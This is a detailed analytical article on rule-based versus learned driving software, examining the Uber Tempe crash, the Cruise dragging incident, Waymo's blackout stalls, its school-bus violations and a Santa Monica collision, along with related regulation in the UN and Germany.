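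This is a good argument for learning graded judgements, because nobody can set a weight for every kind of puddle, but it is less convincing for learning limits. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz point out that a model trained to predict the most likely human trajectory reproduces common behaviour even when it is incorrect. If eight out of ten drivers roll through a stop sign, the most likely trajectory is a rolling stop. Kani told Se that Nvidia tries to filter bad examples out of its training data. Someone has to define a bad example, so a written rule may still shape the model through the choice of data.

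Waymo accepts much of the case for learning. In its August post, it criticises the many specialised modules of its early software as unmaintainable at scale, and argues for fewer, larger models that learn from data what is relevant. But it objects to relying on a single network, because people can't easily understand how such a network reaches a decision. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that even the best AI models still hallucinate and that pure end-to-end systems didn't meet Waymo's safety bar at the scale it operates.

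Waymo hasn't published the test results behind that statement, so outsiders can't judge how far the systems fell short or whether a newer model would do better. Axios also notes that the standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt favour Waymo, which has a head start. Mobileye has a commercial interest too, since it sells the kind of combined system it recommends.

### Rare events and the limits of more data

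Mobileye's argument against relying on ever more data is at least partly mathematical. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, analyse a simple network that sees one common kind of scene and many rare ones. The common scene has two correct answers, but each recording shows only one, so it pushes the network in a random direction. After $T$ training steps, a rare scene with probability $p$ has contributed a useful signal proportional to $pT$, while the random pushes have added up to about $\sqrt{T/d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions in the input. For the signal to stand out, training needs roughly

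$$T \ge \frac{1}{d\,p^2}$$

A scene that is ten times rarer therefore needs a hundred times as many steps. The analysis covers a network with one hidden layer, and the researchers only conjecture that deeper networks do worse. They also cite an error rate that falls as $T^{-0.1}$, so cutting errors a hundredfold would take $10^{20}$ times as much data. That exponent comes from language models, so it is weak evidence about how quickly a driving model's crash rate falls. The researchers acknowledge that end-to-end learning may still work.

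Average performance can also hide a repeated failure. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Driving The Long Tail*, give the example of a fallen motorcyclist lying in the road. If a model fails every time but the scene is extremely rare, the failure barely changes the average error, so training does little to correct it. They propose minimising the worst average error over named types of scene:

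$$\min_\theta \max_s \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim G(s)}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)\big]$$

Here $s$ is a type of scene, $G(s)$ generates variations of it, $f_\theta$ is the model and $\ell$ measures its error. A Mobileye tool called Meteor analyzes the model's failures, generates possible explanations of what they have in common, and searches recorded driving for more examples. In one case, the possible explanation was that the model was failing to detect pedestrians whose legs or heads were hidden. If enough similar scenes also cause errors, Meteor adds them to the training data, and it can generate artificial scenes when it runs out of recorded ones.

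Rare scenes are a problem for checkers as well as end-to-end models, because learned perception may not recognise a fallen motorcyclist as a person. If lidar or radar detects a solid object, a more general rule against hitting anything could still apply, but the car would then have to distinguish a person on the ground from debris it can safely drive over.

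## Tempe and San Francisco: written rules that failed

In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 and in San Francisco in 2023, a self-driving car's sensors detected a woman, but its software failed to recognise her as a person at the critical moment. Written rules then made the outcome worse. During San Francisco's power cut in December 2025, Waymo's cars mostly recognised the dark traffic signals, but a cautious rule left some cars stopped in the road.

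A written rule can fail because it gives the wrong result even when the software applies it correctly, in which case engineers have to rewrite it. A good rule can fail because the software misreads the condition that triggers it. Fixing that takes better perception, or a safer default when perception is unsure. A rule can also work for one car but do harm when hundreds of cars follow it at once. This failure is the hardest of the three to find in advance, because the rule can pass every test on a single car.

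### Tempe: a pedestrian with no predicted path

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, a Volvo with an experimental driving system from the ride-hailing company Uber was travelling north on a road with a limit of 45 mph (72 km/h). A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road from the left, 116 m from the nearest crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h) and killed her. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

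Uber's software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a typical goal for its class. It generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would follow that lane. It assigned no goal to unknown objects, so it treated them as stationary. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, although it could predict a crossing from their movement if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded the object's past positions.

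| Time before impact | Car's speed | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 71 km/h | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | 72 km/h | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | 72 km/h | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | 72 km/h | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | 72 km/h | Alternately vehicle and unknown | Alternately along the left lane and stationary |
| 2.6 s | 72 km/h | Bicycle | Stationary |
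| 2.5 s | 72 km/h | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 s | 70 km/h | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 s | 70 km/h | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian and never predicted that she would cross. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer round her on the right, the side she was walking towards.

Two positions half a second apart are enough to show that something is moving sideways, whatever it is. The software discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions each time it changed its classification of her, so it lost the information it needed to predict her path. Its failure to account for people crossing away from crosswalks is also hard to excuse, because Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times and the company trained its human operators to expect such crossings.

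### One second without braking

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software recognised an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or building up the braking faster than 5 m/s³. The rule for emergencies had three steps:

1. Suppress braking for one second, while the software checks the hazard and looks for another path, or the human operator takes over.
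2. If the hazard remains and braking within both limits can still prevent a collision, brake up to those limits.
3. If it can't, sound an alert and slow down gradually. The car did not brake hard merely to make a collision less severe.

The one-second delay ended 0.2 seconds before impact. Braking within the limits could no longer prevent the collision, so the software sounded the alert and planned a gentle slowdown.

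Uber told the NTSB that it introduced the delay because false alarms would cause needless extreme manoeuvres. It had some reason to worry about sudden braking. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its test cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB doesn't report how many of these 25 crashes followed a false alarm.

Removing the delay alone would have achieved little. The recorded speeds put the car about 22 m from the point of impact when the emergency began. If it had started braking at once but built up the braking at only 5 m/s³, it would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s². By a rough calculation, it would still have hit the woman at about 55 km/h. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 37 km/h. (Both figures ignore any lag in the brakes and the slight braking already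 under way.)

The delay also relied on a human operator to recognise the emergency, but the car did not alert her when the delay began. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB names her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk management as a contributing factor. It concludes that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the impact. Uber had removed the second operator from its test cars a few months earlier.

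### What other designs would have done in Tempe

The Volvo came with its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its system active. In 17 of them, braking gave her time to walk clear, and in the other three the car hit her at less than 10 mph (16 km/h).

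Volvo's simulation assumed ideal sensors, but the British testing organisation Thatcham Research also tested a real car of the same model. It drove the car towards a dummy pushing a bicycle on a closed course, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

Uber rewrote its rules after the crash. The revised software keeps an object's past positions when its class changes, allows for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and brakes in an emergency without delay, even if it can only soften the impact. In Uber's simulation of the crash, this software recognised the woman as a pedestrian at 88 m, started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact, and avoided hitting her. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph (40 km/h) on a one-mile loop.

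The Tempe crash is mainly a case of bad rules. Perception also failed, but the NTSB considers it difficult for any automated driving system to identify objects correctly, and faults Uber for not planning for that. Once the software recognised the emergency, it followed its braking rule as designed, and that rule prohibited hard braking.

### San Francisco 2023: pulling over with a person under the car

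On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise robotaxi was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. After the light turned green, a woman began crossing the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combined the timelines from two investigation reports that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent. He warns readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible.

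| Time from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 s | The woman enters the crosswalk. The Cruise car is travelling at 9 km/h and accelerating. |
| −5.3 s | She leaves the Cruise car's lane. The car has reached 22 km/h. |
| −4.7 s | Oncoming traffic blocks her, and she stops in the Nissan's lane. |
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits her at 35 km/h. |
| −0.78 s | She enters the Cruise car's lane 6.6 m ahead of it. The car is travelling at 30 km/h. |
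| −0.25 s | The Cruise car issues braking and steering commands. |
| 0 s | The Cruise car hits her at 30 km/h, and a front wheel then runs over her. |
| 1.78 s | The car stops. |
| 1.83 s | The car sets off again to pull over, dragging her. |
| 5.8 s | Wheel slip triggers a rule that brings the car to a stop. |
| 8.8 s | The car comes to rest. |

The car dragged her about 20 feet (6 m) at up to 12 km/h. She survived with serious injuries. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. According to Cruise's own account of the order, this was partly because state officials said the company had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash.

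The rule at issue was to pull over after a collision and reach what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition", usually a stop out of the way of traffic. Pulling over is reasonable after another car has scraped a robotaxi's door. Cruise's software could also make an emergency stop and stay where it was. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent found that the car drove on because it had incorrectly determined the woman's location, the part of the car that hit her, and its own position.

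The software classified the collision as a side impact. It relied on tracking from just before the collision, when it had been losing and regaining track of the woman for about two seconds. She was also so close that the car's body blocked much of the lidar's view. A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but neither classified nor tracked them.

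This is a good rule that the car applied because it misread the situation, though Koopman would dispute that the rule was good. He considers it poor design for a car to move on its own after hitting something it can't classify and has presumed to be a person. He thinks the car should have located every vulnerable road user before it moves, including anyone who might be underneath it.

Koopman's proposal changes what the car does when it is unsure. Cruise's car moved because it had no evidence of a person underneath. Under Koopman's rule, it would have stayed still until it had evidence that nobody was there. The drawback is that a car will sometimes block a lane after a harmless bump.

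Remote staff could have settled the question quickly. They connected to the car within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but by then the car was already pulling over. It had waited only a twentieth of a second after stopping. Koopman suggests that public criticism of robotaxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged this haste.

A much cruder rule finally stopped the car. A front wheel spun because the woman's body was resisting the car's movement, and the software responded to the wheel slip without recognising the cause. Without that response, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet (30 m). Before the impact, the software had similarly braked for an object in its lane that it had not identified.

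### A learned prediction that replaced caution

Earlier in the same incident, the Cruise car more than doubled its speed while the woman was crossing in front of it, because a learned model predicted that she would be gone before it arrived. The prediction was correct, but Koopman considers the acceleration inconsistent with a California law that requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to take due care and to either slow down or do whatever else is needed to protect the pedestrian.

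If a written rule had held the car at 9 km/h until the woman left its lane, and the car had then accelerated at the rate it actually did, it would have been more than 10 m further back when she re-entered the lane, by a rough estimate. No one would have needed to foresee that the Nissan would throw her there. Slowing down around people in the road gives a car more time to deal with events that its prediction model leaves out.

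The software also failed to use a warning from the learned model. Just under two seconds before the Nissan hit the woman, the model's predicted paths for the two crossed, but the software did not account for a possible collision between them. Even without that warning, the self-driving car could have avoided hitting her by braking as soon as she entered its lane.

### San Francisco 2025: waiting for confirmation

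On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But they sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and Waymo (2026) told California's transport regulator that a car then waits for an answer.

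Waymo detected the first dark signals around noon and reports that it had no notable difficulty with them for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests began to arrive much faster than usual, and some cars waited at junctions for a reply. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 pm.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The count includes cars held up by ordinary congestion as well as those stopped at dark signals. In more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's summary of a city hearing, someone had to retrieve the car in at least 63 cases. The summary also mentions over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure must be the number of stops, since Waymo had only 829 cars in the area.

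*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the city's fire, police and emergency departments, describes the consequences. The city identified 42 reported incidents involving self-driving cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six in its count for the previous Saturday. A disabled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. A city transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the calls, mostly on hold.

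The agency cautions that its records weren't designed to measure the effects of robotaxis, and that those effects are hard to separate from the effects of the power cut. It also believes that staff were too busy to record many incidents. The backlog at 5 pm doesn't explain every incident, because a Waymo car was already in the way when firefighters reached the substation at 2:20 pm.

### Why the confirmation rule did not scale

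Each car was being careful, and on an ordinary day its caution makes sense. Suppose that one signal in 10,000 is dark, that the software recognises every dark signal, and that it wrongly reports one working signal in 1,000 as dark, perhaps because of glare. If $d$ is the share of signals that are dark and $f$ is the rate of false reports, the chance that a reported signal really is dark is

$$\frac{d}{d+(1-d)f}$$

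With these invented numbers, it is only 9%. A car that treated every such signal as a four-way stop would usually be wrong and might pull out in front of drivers with a green light. If half the signals in a district have lost power, the same formula gives 99.9%, so asking a person adds almost nothing.

The power cut therefore increased requests for confirmation when confirmation was least useful. If ten remote workers each need 30 seconds per request, together they can answer 20 a minute. They can keep up with 15 requests a minute, but at 25 the backlog grows by five cars a minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and the last will wait seven and a half minutes for an answer. Stationary cars also slow the traffic around them, which can lead to further requests. At the hearing, Waymo declined to disclose how many remote workers it has per car.

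Mobileye's calculation for three driving subsystems depended on how often they fail together. Staffing a help desk similarly depends on how often cars need help at the same time. If traffic signals fail one at a time, a few workers can serve a large fleet, but a power cut leaves hundreds of cars needing help at once. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out cellular networks, which may have cut cars off from the help desk. Waymo, however, attributes the delays to the number of requests.

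The cars also got in each other's way. One resident told Fortune (2025) that five Waymo cars were crowding the junction outside his home. According to a post from Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and remote staff treat each car separately.

### Rules for a whole fleet

Waymo introduced the confirmation rule during its early deployment and says it worked in smaller outages. The company can now mark a region as blacked out, so that its cars there send fewer confirmation requests. Marking a region tells the software that $d$ in the formula has risen. Waymo has also added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so that staff can step in sooner.

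Both changes should help with the next power cut, but neither specifies what a car should do if nobody answers its request for confirmation. An engineer could add a time limit, after which the car treats the signal as a four-way stop or pulls out of traffic and parks. Proceeding without an answer brings back some of the risk that confirmation was meant to remove, so parking is the safer choice where there is space. Asking earlier would also help, because the car could still choose another street.

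Suspending the service is a limited fallback because the cars are still on the road. Incident reports to the city peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had stopped offering rides and while it was trying to park its cars or bring them back. If Waymo had suspended the service earlier, using a threshold for how long cars waited for replies, it would have had fewer cars to clear.

Koopman's remedy for the Cruise crash was also to have the car wait for a person. That rule should put much less strain on remote staff, because hundreds of cars rarely have collisions in the same hour. An earthquake could be an exception. San Francisco's agencies want regulators to require robotaxi companies to have emergency plans that are scaled to the size of their fleets and tested in joint exercises with the city.

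## Waymo near schools: stopped buses and a child struck in Santa Monica

When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and extends a stop sign. Drivers must stop and wait until the bus switches off its signals, however long that takes, so the rule is a natural candidate for a hard constraint. School districts in Austin, Texas, and Atlanta, Georgia, nevertheless counted more than 30 cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses during the 2025–26 school year and the months before it. In January 2026, a Waymo car also hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, where the rules set a maximum speed but did not specify the right one.

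### Stopping for the bus, then driving on

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached the right side of a stopped school bus from a side street. According to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the car stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus near children who were getting off, and continued past the extended stop arm on the other side. NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October. It considered it very likely that similar incidents had happened before, since Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

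In its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributed the problem to a software release of 20 August that changed how its cars predicted other road users' intentions. The cars had a feature that kept them from getting in the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. After the release, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the way.

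In the terms of nuTonomy's rulebooks, courtesy outranked the duty to stay stopped. The courtesy feature predated the August release but had not caused this behaviour until the predictions changed. Engineers could therefore have tested the bus rule thoroughly with the old prediction method and found nothing wrong. A rule that depended only on the bus's signals, and not on its predicted path, would not have had this weakness.

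Waymo's remedy was to stop the courtesy feature from overriding the bus rule. Because Waymo owns the cars, it could install the new software before it filed the recall:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases the software with the new prediction method |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens its investigation |
| 5 November | Waymo starts installing the fix |
| 17 November | Waymo finishes installing it |
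| 20 November | Austin's school district, citing 19 violations, demands that Waymo stop driving at school bus times |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 11, 13 and 19 December | Cameras on Austin's buses record further violations |
| 12 January 2026 | Another violation brings Austin's total to 24 |
| 25 March | A Waymo car passes another Austin bus while it is loading children |
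| 6 November | NHTSA opens a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles |

The district told Waymo that five of the violations came after its 5 November letter about the update, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Some of those cars may not have had the new software yet, but that can't explain the violations in December and later.

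The stated cause may not explain all the earlier violations either. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta* (2025) reports six violations in that city since May, three months before the August release. Waymo linked 12 citations to the courtesy feature, but the Austin district told CBS News that Waymo had received its 20th citation there by 1 December. So at least eight of Austin's citations had another cause, or one Waymo had not yet identified.

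Nobody has reported an injury from these incidents, but some happened close to children. The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* describes a car that slowed but did not stop completely on 19 December while an adult and a child crossed in front of it to reach a bus. Children were visible in seven of the 22 Austin videos recorded by then.

### A remote worker's wrong answer

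The violation on 12 January had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs it from video. At about 7:55 am, a school bus stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The street has two lanes each way, a turning lane and no median. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

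Three human drivers then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a question to a remote worker: "is this a school bus with active signals?" While the car waited, another driver passed in the lane to its right. The worker, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the driver behind it followed.

The car was right to stop and to query the worker about the fact that determined whether the rule applied. But the worker's answer was false, and the car relied on it. A better ranking of rules can't prevent this kind of error, and neither can Waymo's trajectory checker if it relies on the same answer.

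The NTSB has not yet said why the worker answered "No" or what the worker could see. NHTSA had already asked Waymo, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, to describe the role of remote assistance around stopped school buses and the criteria the car or a worker uses to decide that the car may proceed.

One such criterion could combine the worker's answer with the car's own estimate. Suppose the car puts the chance that the signals are active at 90%, and remote workers answer such questions wrongly 2% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is still

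$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.02}{0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.1 \times 0.98} \approx 16\%$$

With these invented numbers, one answer isn't enough to justify driving on. If a second worker also answered "No", and their mistakes were independent, the chance would fall to about 0.4%. But two people looking at the same blurred picture may well make the same mistake.

A car waiting at a school bus has less reason to hurry than one blocking a junction during a power cut, because the bus will switch off its signals and drive away once the children are on board. The car can then proceed without anyone's help.

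The bus rule also needs a condition for when it ends. Texas law requires drivers to stop and remain stopped. The Austin district's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, complained that Waymo's cars treated a school bus like a stop sign, where a driver stops once and then goes when the way is clear. An engineer could write the rule so that a car that has stopped for a bus stays there until it has positive evidence that the lights are off and the arm is folded away. The worker could then answer "No" only after seeing the signals go off, not merely because the worker couldn't see any.

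Some of the other violations may also have involved perception. In early December, Hafezizadeh let Waymo use a car park and seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour test with two of its cars. Waymo later said that it had collected data on "various light patterns and conditions" with the district. Waymo would have little need for that data if the only fault were in how the rules were ranked, but it hasn't published a cause for the violations that occurred after the fix.

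### Whether the fix worked

In its recall query, NHTSA will examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency as saying that "a majority of incidents" came after the remedy date. The query is not a finding that the remedy failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that NHTSA's filing keeps the total number of incidents confidential and lists only eight citations from Austin.

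That makes the majority hard to interpret. At least 19 of Austin's first 24 violations had happened by 20 November 2025, three days after Waymo finished the fix, so NHTSA's count must either include later incidents that the district had not reported by January or leave out many of the earlier ones.

The rate of violations could also have fallen sharply even if most of them came after the fix, because the period after it was much longer. For example, if there were 20 violations in the two months before the fix and 27 in the nine school months after it, most would have come after the fix even though the monthly rate fell by 70%. The lower rate would still be a failure for a hard constraint, which allows no violations.

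In reply to the query, Waymo said it has made significant improvements and has "received no citations since March 2026", according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). If true, this is encouraging, particularly in Austin, where all 519 school buses have cameras that record passing vehicles. But the period includes the summer holidays, and a car that passes a bus without a camera may never receive a citation.

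In December 2025, Waymo said that the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) suggests that this is a low standard, citing an estimate that drivers in the US illegally pass school buses 42 million times a year. Outsiders can't test Waymo's claim without knowing how often its cars meet a stopped bus, a number NHTSA asked for in its December letter. Waymo has said only that its cars encounter school buses thousands of times a week. If the fleet had 3,000 encounters a week and obeyed the rule in 99.9% of them, it would still commit three violations a week.

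Austin's school police instead compare Waymo with individual drivers. They had issued more than 7,000 violations, and about 98% of the people who received one in the first semester did not receive a second, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. Waymo received 24. The comparison is somewhat unfair because a fleet meets far more buses than one person does. But Waymo's cars share their software, so a fault that one citation reveals can recur in any of them until engineers find the cause.

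### Keeping the cars away from the buses

The Austin district wanted Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 am and from 3 to 7 pm until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused, according to the district. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, asks what criteria a company should use to decide whether to keep operating when it has proof that its software is breaking a traffic law. He notes that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars.

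The district's proposal has a technical advantage over a better bus detector because it depends on the time of day, which a car can reliably tell. But Waymo would have to stop service for more than eight hours every school day, including both rush hours. A narrower rule could keep cars off streets with school bus stops at the times when buses use them, although buses sometimes run late or change their routes.

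### Seventeen miles per hour beside a school queue

On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 am, a Waymo car dropped off a passenger outside an elementary school in Santa Monica. The empty car then turned left at a stop sign and drove north past five vehicles queuing in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last vehicle and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV ahead. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the car's speed as 17 mph (27 km/h). The car braked but hit her near its front right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

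The car stopped almost immediately and stayed in its lane. A remote worker called emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. This is close to what Koopman thought the Cruise car in San Francisco should have done.

Waymo says that its car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge, and that it braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. The braking therefore reduced the car's kinetic energy by a factor of at least

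$$\left(\frac{17}{6}\right)^2 \approx 8$$

If the car had started braking at about 16 mph instead of 17, it would have stopped just before reaching the girl instead of hitting her at 6 mph. Under constant braking, the square of the speed falls by the same amount over a given distance, whatever the initial speed. Here it fell by $17^2 - 6^2 = 253$, so the car could have stopped in that distance from $\sqrt{253}$, or about 16 mph.

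| Speed before braking | Speed at the point of impact |
|---|---|
| 25 mph (the limit) | 19 mph |
| 20 mph | 12 mph |
| 17 mph | 6 mph |
| 16 mph | 2 mph |
| 15 mph | Stops short |

The calculation assumes that the car brakes equally hard from every speed, starts braking at the same point on the road, and slowed from 17 mph to exactly 6 mph before hitting the girl. A faster car travels further before its brakes respond, so the first two impact speeds are probably too low. A slower car might have missed her without stopping. She came from the car's left and had almost crossed its path when the right headlight reached her, so a fraction of a second more might have let her get clear.

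A speed of 15 mph looks correct only in hindsight. If she had come out a little later, leaving the car one metre less to brake in, it would have hit her at about 7 mph if it had been travelling at 15 mph, or 11 mph if it had been travelling at 17 (assuming braking at 8 m/s²). Each reduction in speed prevents some collisions and makes others less severe, but no speed above a crawl prevents them all. Slowing down adds little delay, since driving 100 m takes only 1.8 seconds longer at 15 mph than at 17, and this car had no passengers to delay.

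### Legal speed and appropriate caution

The speed limit at the crash site was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone ended about 40 feet (12 m) before it. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the car was probably speeding moments earlier. The NTSB has not said so, and the recorded speed doesn't prove it. If the car left the zone at exactly 15 mph and began braking about 3 m before the impact, a gentle acceleration of 0.7 m/s² would have been enough to reach 17 mph in between.

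Even if the car never exceeded a limit, it may have driven too fast for the circumstances, since the danger to children extended past the sign. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby, and asks whether the car "exercised appropriate caution". Under Mobileye's test for blocked views, the car would be responsible unless the girl was running faster than the car's average speed while braking, about 18 km/h.

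Waymo says that, according to its own peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. Assuming braking at 8 m/s² from 17 mph, that driver would have started braking about a quarter of a second later than the car did. The result is plausible as a comparison of reaction times, but if the model gives the human driver the same initial speed as the car, it can't show whether a careful parent would have driven past that queue at 17 mph.

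NHTSA is also examining how Waymo intends its cars to behave in and around school zones at drop-off and pick-up times, and what the car did after the impact. The NTSB published a preliminary report on the collision in March 2026, without a probable cause, and plans to issue safety recommendations.

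## Laws that set limits and laws that ask for judgement

The Waymo car that hit a child in Santa Monica was subject to two kinds of law. One was a speed limit, which an engineer can copy into the software as a number. The other was a duty of care, which doesn't specify a speed, and NHTSA is still examining whether 17 mph beside a school queue was cautious enough.

Laws for self-driving cars include both numerical limits and requirements that call for judgement. A company can build a limit into its planner. Where the law requires judgement, the company has to convince a regulator that its car's judgement is good enough, which is harder when that judgement comes from a trained model.

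### A formula for cut-ins

UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that keep their lane by themselves on roads with no pedestrians or cyclists and a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. When a slower vehicle cuts in, the car must avoid a collision if

$$TTC > \frac{v_{rel}}{2 \times 6} + 0.35$$

Here $v_{rel}$ is how much faster the car is than the other vehicle, in metres per second, and $TTC$ is the time to collision, the gap divided by $v_{rel}$. $TTC$ is measured when the other vehicle's front wheel is 30 cm past the lane marking. The first term allows for braking at 6 m/s² and the second for a delay of 0.35 seconds. If the car is 10 m/s faster, the threshold is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 m. The requirement assumes that the other vehicle keeps a steady speed and that its sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

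An engineer could code this directly, but the regulation covers only what the car does, so a learned planner can comply without containing the formula. Its maker can offer track tests and simulations as evidence. Those tests sample only some speeds and gaps, and nobody can tell from inspecting a trained network how it will behave at values in between.

Guidance attached to the regulation gives reaction times for a "competent and careful" driver, who takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. It would be much harder to give the speed at which such a driver passes a queue of parents' cars outside a school.

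### Germany: human life first

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in July 2021 to allow cars without a driver in approved areas. Section 1e, as summarised in the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2021), requires these cars to have a system for avoiding accidents. If an accident is unavoidable, the system must give human life the highest priority. If it can't avoid endangering someone's life, it must not weigh people by personal characteristics.

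These clauses follow the work of a government ethics commission that reported in 2017. *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* (Kriebitz, Max and Lütge, 2022) lists former constitutional judges, ethicists and representatives of religious denominations among the commission's members. The commission rejected offsetting one person's life against another's, but accepted that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.

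An engineer can code the priority of human life much as nuTonomy would, by ranking harm to people above damage to property. But this ranking applies when harm is unavoidable, so it doesn't determine how much a car should slow down for a small risk in ordinary traffic.

The ban on personal characteristics is easy to code in a planner with a written harm formula, and the Munich planner leaves out age and gender. An end-to-end model receives camera images in which a person's age is often visible, so its designers can't delete that input. A regulator could simulate unavoidable collisions, change only the pedestrian's apparent age, and check whether the car's trajectory changes. Extra care around children in ordinary traffic remains legal, because the clause covers only unavoidable danger to life.

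Kriebitz and colleagues point out that the act doesn't define personal characteristics. It leaves open whether a car that must hit one of two people may choose the one crossing illegally. The Munich planner's responsibility term would give less weight to that person's risk, so its legality in Germany is uncertain. The act also doesn't specify whether a car may hit one person to spare several. Kriebitz and colleagues think the act probably follows the commission's view against offsetting lives, but they want public authorities, not companies, to settle the question.

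### When a German car can't continue legally

If a car can continue only by breaking traffic law, section 1e requires it to enter a minimal-risk state, which means stopping in the safest possible place with its hazard lights on. Under the government's bill, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), the car then proposes a manoeuvre to a human "technical supervisor" and sends the data needed to judge it. For example, a car behind a broken-down van might stop, propose crossing a solid centre line, and wait for the supervisor's approval.

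The car must therefore obey a hard constraint unless a person grants an exception. An engineer can build this into a hand-coded or a learned planner if the software can recognise when every proposed trajectory breaks a traffic rule.

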